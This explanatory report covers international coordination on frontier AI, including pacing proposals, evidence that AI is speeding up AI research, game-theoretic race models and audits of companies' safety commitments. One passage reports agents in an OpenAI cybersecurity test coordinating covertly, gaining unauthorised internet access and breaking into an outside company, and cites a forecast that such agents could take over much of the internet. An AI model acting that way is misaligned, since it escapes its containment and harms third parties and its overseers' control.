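# International coordination on frontier AI after company and national commitments

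## What international coordination on frontier AI means

International coordination on frontier AI is the attempt by governments to agree on how developers should build the most capable AI systems, and perhaps on how fast. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. A model that led the field last year may therefore not count this year. General-purpose models can write, program, do mathematics and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job.

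Only a few organisations build frontier models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* places six in the top tier of a leaderboard on which people vote between the answers of rival models. As of March 2026, these were the American companies Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, followed by the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. The votes measure which answers people like, so they are only a rough guide to which models could do the most harm. An agreement without the United States or without China would miss some of the developers it was meant to cover.

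### Levels and objects of coordination

Rules for these developers can come from the developers themselves, from a legislature, or from governments acting together.

A *company commitment* is a safety promise that a developer makes publicly without being legally required to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to "embedded evaluators", outside experts with ongoing, employee-like access who check whether the company does what it says. Anthropic can make or withdraw this promise on its own authority.

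*National law* covers every developer within a legislature's jurisdiction, including those that made no voluntary commitments. In August 2026 IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) proposed that Congress legislate on incident reporting, whistleblowers, and how developers disclose and manage the risks of automated AI research. California already has a law in this area, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025.

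An *agreement between states* binds governments to each other. IFP wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities. No court or police force can enforce such guidelines on the two governments, so the guidelines would probably hold only as long as each side believed the other was following them. Much of the subject therefore concerns *verification*, which is how the parties check each other's compliance.

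At any of these levels, the parties can agree about safety practices or about the pace of development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. A rule on safety practices might require developers to run certain automated research systems on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. A rule on pace might cap how far capabilities may rise within a given period. The two overlap, since a demanding safety test takes time to pass, but they affect developers differently. A company that runs its experiments on isolated machines loses some convenience but may still release the best model. A cap limits how far the company can compete on capabilities, so it will want to know that its rivals have accepted the same limit.

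### Pacing, halts and recursive self-improvement

*Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A *halt* is an agreed stop to training more capable models, for a set time or until the parties meet certain conditions. Amodei explicitly favors pacing. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align them (make them reliably do what their developers intend) and to let outsiders confirm the result. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Anthropic's position a few months earlier had left more room for a halt. In June 2026, the company called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow frontier development or pause it temporarily,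 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

IFP fairly criticizes "pacing" as a vague word that could cover many policies. Under the if-then definition it proposes, governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, incentives would push it to shift computing power and staff towards making the research safer or spreading the use of existing AI. Capabilities could still improve much faster under this scheme than they do today. People who endorse pacing may therefore disagree about whether anything should slow from its present speed.

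Many people are discussing pace now because of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord counts both an AI system that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new system as recursive self-improvement.

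Companies use "recursive self-improvement" in a looser and a stricter sense, which makes their statements look more contradictory than they are. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses the term for the end point, a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. It says "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. Three months later, Amodei used the term for the trend toward that end point when he wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry.

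### The argument for limiting pace

Testing and control take time, and much of that time does not shrink when AI development speeds up. Stanford HAI notes that evaluations meant to last for years now saturate within months. Once every leading model scores near the top, a test provides little information. The scientists who write the International AI Safety Report, a review backed by 30 countries, had the same problem. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the scientists had to publish an early update in October 2025, nine months after the first edition.

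Defences can also lag for physical reasons. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one recipient at a time. They are less worried about computer security, where attack and defence might both move as fast as AI allows.

Another concern is keeping control of the AI systems themselves. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and lose the expertise to fix them. In July 2026 OpenAI assigned about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, an outside AI company. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months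 a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet, though this is one executive's forecast.

These harms can all spread beyond the country where the developer works, because pathogens travel and rogue agents can run on any server they can reach. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who foresee this might threaten or take pre-emptive action. Each country therefore has a stake in how fast the others develop AI. But competition puts pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, as 1,386 employees of frontier companies say in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

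There are real objections. IFP finds that serious risk is harder to measure than the progress of automation, and that the case for it depends more on qualitative argument. Chan and colleagues concede that AI might surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally, that laboratory experiments and supply chains would slow its effects on the world, and that AI could also speed up safety research. Delay would also harm people if it postponed medical cures. And a government with the power to slow research could use that power against every company except one it favours.

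The argument holds even if AI development does not accelerate, since evaluators already struggle at the present speed. But acceleration makes it urgent, and there are data on whether development is accelerating.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic has published the most direct figures on automation. Its September 2026 index measures how much of the company's research and development its model Claude performs, using a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in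 August, more than 90% of work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

Anthropic drew these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges two weaknesses: there is no standard method for such measurements, and AI systems help judge the work of AI systems. The share of work led by Claude probably did rise, since loose grading alone is unlikely to explain a change from 1% to 26%, but the exact level is less certain.

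The share of the work that AI does is also different from the resulting gain in speed. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI reduces that half to nothing, the project goes only twice as fast, because everything else takes as long as before. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports an example at Anthropic, where human review of code has become the bottleneck.

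Estimates differ on how much help from AI it would take to double the overall rate of progress. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that it would need roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is very sceptical of that estimate. It takes the estimate to imply that researchers would have to work about 40 times faster, and guesses that 5 times would be enough. In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its speed.

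Outside measurements are mixed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. That speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. It also came well before AI systems led any notable share of research. IFP reports that as of August 2026 Epoch's data showed no sign of a more recent speed-up, while Anthropic's own benchmarking put its new Mythos models on a steeper trend line.

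The newest evidence suggests that AI development is accelerating. On 5 November 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review based on about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. The reporters Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. The reviewers ruled out growth in the computation used to train models as the cause, and their best guess was that AI was responsible for much of the change.

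They also gave reasons for doubt. The doubling may hold only for tasks that a program or language model can grade, not for messier work. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest figure look larger. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of the conclusions but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He defended heavy redactions because, he said, the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. This is the best evidence so far because outsiders saw internal data, but it covers only one company and nobody else can fully check it. A foreign government that wanted to know how fast Anthropic was moving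 would face the same difficulty and receive less goodwill.

What might happen next is the subject of the paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, and they ask whether software improvements alone could cause one. Their model is a single equation:

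dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of effective research labour, λ measures how much extra labour adds, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. If r is below 1, diminishing returns make the growth rate fall over time.

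The paper averages historical estimates from three subfields of AI to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

The paper acknowledges that this calculation could be wrong for several reasons. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r extends below 1. The historical data come from years in which compute grew rapidly, so the estimates may attribute to software some gains that came from hardware. Other omissions, such as improvements made after a model's main training run, have the opposite effect. A software-only explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody yet knows whether they do. Training runs can also take three months or more, and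 Ord stresses this kind of delay. Growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, and he concludes that such growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. He also describes growth that outpaces any exponential but never becomes infinite. The distinction may matter little to diplomats, since a tenfold speed-up in a year and a half would overtake most treaty negotiations in either case.

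Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are likely approaching it. They want governments to prepare, first by finding out what is happening inside the companies. They note that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators developers must report. They also recommend that states negotiate agreements against destabilising development and fund research into verification.

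### The claim about sequence

A common view of how governments might reach such agreements, and the one tested here, is that company action comes first, national rules second and international agreement third. On this view, each step prepares the next, because companies show what is workable, laws make it binding at home, and governments with working rules of their own have something to offer one another. Amodei's three steps follow a similar path, from one company to coordination among companies in democracies and then to the world, although he says they need not come strictly in that order.

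Different kinds of evidence bear on different links in this chain. Formal models of races address whether one company can keep holding back while others compete, and audits of past commitments show how often companies kept voluntary promises. Case reports from 2026 cover what developers did when they slowed down and what they then asked of governments. Comparing statutes can show how far one country's rules apply to developers elsewhere. The history of a handful of dangerous technologies can show whether domestic rules came before treaties, and the diplomatic record shows what the United States and China have so far been willing to accept. Treaty drafts and engineering studies address whether anyone could write a limit on the pace of development and check compliance. Surveys and simulation exercises are weaker evidence because they record what people expect, or how they behave when nothing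 is at stake.

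## Models of AI races: why restraint by one company or country may not last

A developer that slows down while its rivals carry on may lose customers and influence without making anyone safer. Whether this happens depends on what the rivals want and what they expect of each other. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, lets researchers state assumptions about both exactly and work out what follows. The conclusions are deduced from those assumptions rather than observed, and they depend on *payoffs*, numbers representing how much a player values each outcome.

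### Two games with different remedies

Suppose A and B, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to hold back or race. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, a player does best when it races and the other holds back. The numbers here are illustrative, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

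Suppose two companies or countries, A and B, must each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Assuring A that B will hold back doesn't help, because A would still gain by racing. An agreement has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing whoever cheats.

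The *stag hunt* is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint now has a payoff of 5, and racing against a rival that holds back has a payoff of only 3. A player might value the outcomes this way if it thought any race, even one it won, carried a serious risk of disaster.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
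| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by copying B. This game has two *Nash equilibria*, combinations of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In one, both hold back, and in the other, both race. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is more than one in three. Two governments in a stag hunt may therefore need only assurance, meaning a way to show each other what they are doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, they also need penalties.

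In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. Supporters of a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those assumptions, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to override democracy at home. Informed states would therefore prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if they expected others to.

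This is a good reply to someone who accepts the assumptions, but it is less convincing to anyone else. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a technology that spread gradually through economies might not give its first developer a decisive advantage. The danger of war would then be smaller, but the commercial incentive to get ahead would remain.

Other theorists have reached the opposite result. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the shared catastrophe is. If a player is sure that its rival will deploy a dangerous system, it faces the disaster whether or not it deploys one too, so only the prize for coming first affects its choice. The same thing happens in the right-hand column of the stag hunt table, where racing beats holding back. Whether a player holds back therefore depends largely on whether it can come to expect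 restraint from its rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise lists four assumptions behind the case for racing, one of which is that some other actor is racing or probably will.

Some evidence suggests that executives see themselves in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements are weak evidence, though, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to believe that it would stop if they did.

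### Trading safety for speed

Developers can also choose how careful to be, which the two tables leave out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between *n* teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and µ, then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

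A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds *x* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

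s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the probability of disaster that follows from their formulas when µ is 1.5.

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
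| **2 teams, e = 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |

µ and *e* have not been measured in the real world, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing what raises or lowers the danger. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by cutting corners. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, more teams can make it safer, because a larger field is more likely to include a team capable enough to win without taking risks. Lower enmity always helps, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it through shared technology, joint projects and mergers.

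"Racing to the Precipice" reports a surprising result: information increases the danger. When every team's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, the level of enmity between teams. At that level, it is just fast enough that the second team can't gain by taking more risks. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Teams that learn they are nearly level give up almost all caution.

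If that result held generally, governments would have a reason to keep their AI programmes secret from each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that it depends on an assumption. Armstrong and colleagues let the team with the highest score win for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the state that is behind some chance of winning through luck:

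P(i wins) = exp(m × kᵢ) / [exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ)]

Here *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, and *m* is how decisive the race is. A state with a lead of 0.1 in *k* wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1 and over 99% of the time if *m* is 50.

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart but cut safety to win if they are close. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so openness about capabilities usually lowers the risk. They use the atomic bomb to illustrate the danger of not knowing a rival's capabilities. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

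It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and training a larger version of a familiar model seems to fit. If so, AI may be a case where openness about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence over safety, because each side relies partly on the other's caution. This matters for AI because a developer in second place can still release a dangerous model.

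### How long a breach can go unnoticed

In both of these models, the players choose once and have no agreement to break. In practice, companies and countries deal with each other repeatedly, so a player that cheats today may face retaliation later. That threat can make restraint last even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Let *T* be the payoff in each period for cheating while the other side holds back, *R* the payoff for mutual restraint and *P* the payoff for mutual racing. Suppose a breach goes unnoticed for *k* periods, after which both sides race forever. The cheat gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* from then on, while an honest player would get *R* throughout. Let *d* be the weight a player puts on the next period relative to this one. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

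d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

This illustrative example uses the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma table (*T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1) and sets *d* to 0.9. The right-hand side is then 2/4, or 0.5. If a breach stays hidden for six periods, the left-hand side is 0.53 and the agreement holds. At seven periods it is 0.48 and the agreement fails. Complying yields a total payoff of 30, while cheating yields 28.7 with six hidden periods and 30.9 with seven.

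The limit is sensitive to the other numbers. If the prize for cheating, *T*, rises from 5 to 9, the agreement survives only if cheating stays hidden for no more than two periods. If players become less patient and *d* falls to 0.8, the limit is three periods. Faster AI research would probably raise *T*, since a month of secret work would produce a larger lead, so inspectors would have to detect cheating sooner to keep an existing agreement stable. The formula also assumes that the victim can still retaliate when it discovers the cheating. If a few months of secret racing brought a permanent victory, the threat of retaliation would not deter cheating.

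Fudenberg and Koh study the same problem in a fuller model. Two firms advance their technology at equal speed until each stops for good, and the risk of a disaster that would end all profits depends on the more advanced firm's technology. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point, because a firm at that point knows that its rival, once left alone in the race, would also want to stop. But if the firms learn of a stop too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

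In the model, each firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop under any conditions. With enough suspicion, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because at middling levels of trust, quicker detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Governments may therefore need some confidence in each other's intentions as well as good monitoring tools.

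After Amodei's essay, the same two economists returned to the question in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In their model, firms can slow down and speed up again, which is closer to pacing than a permanent stop is. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible when the most advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

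The outcome depends on the *effective hazard*, a measure of how much disaster risk reduces the value of racing. The firms can sustain joint pacing only if this hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). Racing by everyone is stable only if it is at most (1 − *g*)α. In one example, with *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms race. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium but racing at every stage is not. Between the two limits, either can happen.

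Fudenberg and Koh test whether one firm can restrain itself in that middle range by setting the hazard at 0.9 and letting a firm with a small lead slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader's slowdown is worth 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 for racing from the beginning. The difference is only 1.5%, but a firm that cares only about profit would still race. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the losses to society.

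A firm that secretly races for a time *L* gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before anyone can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, joint pacing holds only if *L* stays below some limit, as in the simple formula. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten *L*. They also find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, so safety research has strategic value beyond preventing accidents.

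### Whether the leader can slow down alone

A country that is far enough ahead might not need an agreement. The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this, since the leader in a race with public capabilities takes more precautions when its lead is larger. Whether the United States could delay without an agreement therefore depends on how far ahead it is and how long a delay is proposed.

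Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, puts American frontier systems "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones, though it calls such estimates uncertain. It argues that the United States could extend that lead to 12 to 24 months with tighter export controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in that policy.

A 2025 essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, gives a larger figure. It says the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which it equates with a lead of one to two years. This estimate measures the lead in compute rather than in models, and a country can have far more chips without its best model being equally far ahead. Anthropic attributes the smaller gap between models partly to chips that evade export controls and to *distillation*, training a model on the outputs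 of a better one.

Some proposed safety measures would barely reduce this lead. The 2025 essay estimates that the safety laws then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and the next round perhaps another 1%. Together, these would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8 times. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, the lead would shrink by less than a week. The common argument that any safety rule would let China win the race is therefore weak, at least for rules on disclosure and testing.

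Slowing development itself uses up much more of a lead. The best-known proposal with a fixed length, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, asked for a pause of at least six months. A six-month pause would use up most or all of a lead of several months, but only part of a lead of one or two years. The kind of pacing Amodei favours has no fixed length.

A country that slows down alone can choose how quickly to use up its lead, but the total delay can't exceed the lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and halves its speed while Chinese developers continue as before. The lead disappears after a year. At three-quarters speed it lasts two years, but in both cases American developers have given up six months of progress by then.

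*America First*, an essay written in response to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, questions whether Chinese developers would continue as before if American developers slowed down. If Chinese developers progress largely by learning from American models, slowing those models might slow everyone, even without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and calls for measuring how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones.

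Dependence of this kind would probably help less than it first appears. A developer that is six months behind still has six months of existing work to copy, so it could catch up even if the leader stopped advancing, though it couldn't move ahead by copying. If the United States slowed down alone, it might therefore lose its lead without falling behind China. Some Americans would accept that for the sake of safety and others would not. *America First* also points out that Chinese teams have invented techniques that American developers now use, so imitation isn't the only way Chinese developers make progress.

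A lead may itself prevent accidents. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader that lets the laggard catch up may therefore remove the laggard's reason for caution.

Researchers also disagree about whether a large lead makes cooperation easier. Anthropic expects close competition to push companies into releasing models without prudent testing and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It thinks talks with China go best when the United States is well ahead. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the case for a truce is strongest when the race is close. It uses the example of a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a nine-and-a-half-mile head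 start might reasonably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

These claims are more compatible than they look. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports Anthropic's fear about what close rivals do without an agreement, and the footrace analogy gives close rivals a reason to want one. A leader has less reason to accept a truce, especially if the race has what Goldstein and Salib call momentum, where each extra step ahead is worth more than the one before. Recursive self-improvement could have this effect.

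A company has less room to slow down than its country does. Several American developers compete near the frontier, so any one that slows down risks being overtaken by the others before China catches up. Its lead over them may be much shorter than the American lead over China. A national rule that slowed all of them together could use that whole national lead, which no single company can do. This supports the step from company action to national rules, but it also suggests that a country acting alone runs out of time unless an international agreement follows.

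### The payoffs nobody has measured

The models reach different conclusions mainly because they use different payoffs. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster harms every team equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that skips safety procedures endangers itself but not its rivals, so the model doesn't describe an engineered virus or a group of rogue agents.

The value of winning is just as uncertain. The Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) disputes the idea that the first to build AI with general human-level ability gains a decisive advantage. It warns that this belief could be dangerous even if false, because either government might take drastic action if it thought the other was ahead. Leaders' behaviour depends more on the payoffs they expect than on the true ones. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that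 self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, but leaders would have to believe that a moratorium served their interests.

Most of the models also have two players, each with a single set of goals. In a real government, security officials, economic ministries and politicians want different things, and companies lobby all of them. These models therefore leave out domestic disputes that could cause an agreement between two countries to fail.

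No one has measured the chance of disaster or the value of a six-month lead well enough to say which game the United States and China are playing. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a moderate change in the effective hazard is enough to turn an unstoppable race into one that self-interest would restrain. Developers' behaviour is better evidence of their payoffs than interviews are, because a developer that gives up revenue to keep a safety promise shows how much it values that promise.

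## Checks on whether companies kept their safety commitments

Company action can prepare the way for national rules only if companies keep their promises even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Researchers can now check whether companies have kept them, because many signed the same public commitments in 2023 and 2024 and have had time to act on them.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

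In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses, and let outsiders do so too ("red-teaming")
- share information about risks with governments and with each other
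- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from theft
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- help people recognise audio and images made by AI
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how safe they are
- research the risks AI poses to society
- use AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change

The promises had no deadlines. The companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

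The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 were more international and did set a deadline. Britain and South Korea secured them from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China among the signatories, alongside the large American developers. By the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each company promised to publish a *safety framework* setting out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The British government had by then added more organisations to its list of signatories, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

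The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. Taken literally, this promise requires a company to stop even if its rivals continue.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

The most thorough check on the first set of promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

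The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The leading developers did better than the overall average suggests. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Some of those ten mostly don't develop models, so a commitment to protect model weights barely applied to them.

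Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit only the lower figure.) Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero. The average score was 34% for rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities and 92% for marking AI-made audio and images. However, companies that made no such content received the points for marking it automatically. The eight that did make it averaged 84%.

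All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also helps them promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Sharing this information matters for international coordination because a government can't vouch for a developer to other governments if it knows only what the developer makes public.

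A zero in this audit doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. The companies promised to publish evidence only under the item on public reporting, and a company might keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves. A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the White House text was too vague to support a stricter test.

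The audit also doesn't show whether the promises changed what companies did. A company that was already testing its models in 2022 would score as well as one that started because of its promise. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were a better match for the text of the commitments.

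### How a safety framework works

The Seoul commitments were easier to check than earlier ones because companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A safety framework sets out a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, and the safeguards the developer must then have in place.

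Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The matching safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), include programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones, limits on who can get exemptions, and protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic began applying them in May 2025.

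The test has been harder to apply than the threshold suggests. When it revised the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and developers release stronger models before such studies end. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, though a less cautious company could have taken the same results as permission to proceed without them.

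A threshold also has little effect unless somebody has the authority to act on it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found problems with how several companies would act on theirs. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

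### Seoul two years later

The Index is the newest broad review of developers' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked seven outside experts to grade nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. One indicator is adherence to the Seoul commitments. These are the overall grades and the grades in two of the six areas, one of which, "existential safety", covers preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

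| Developer | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
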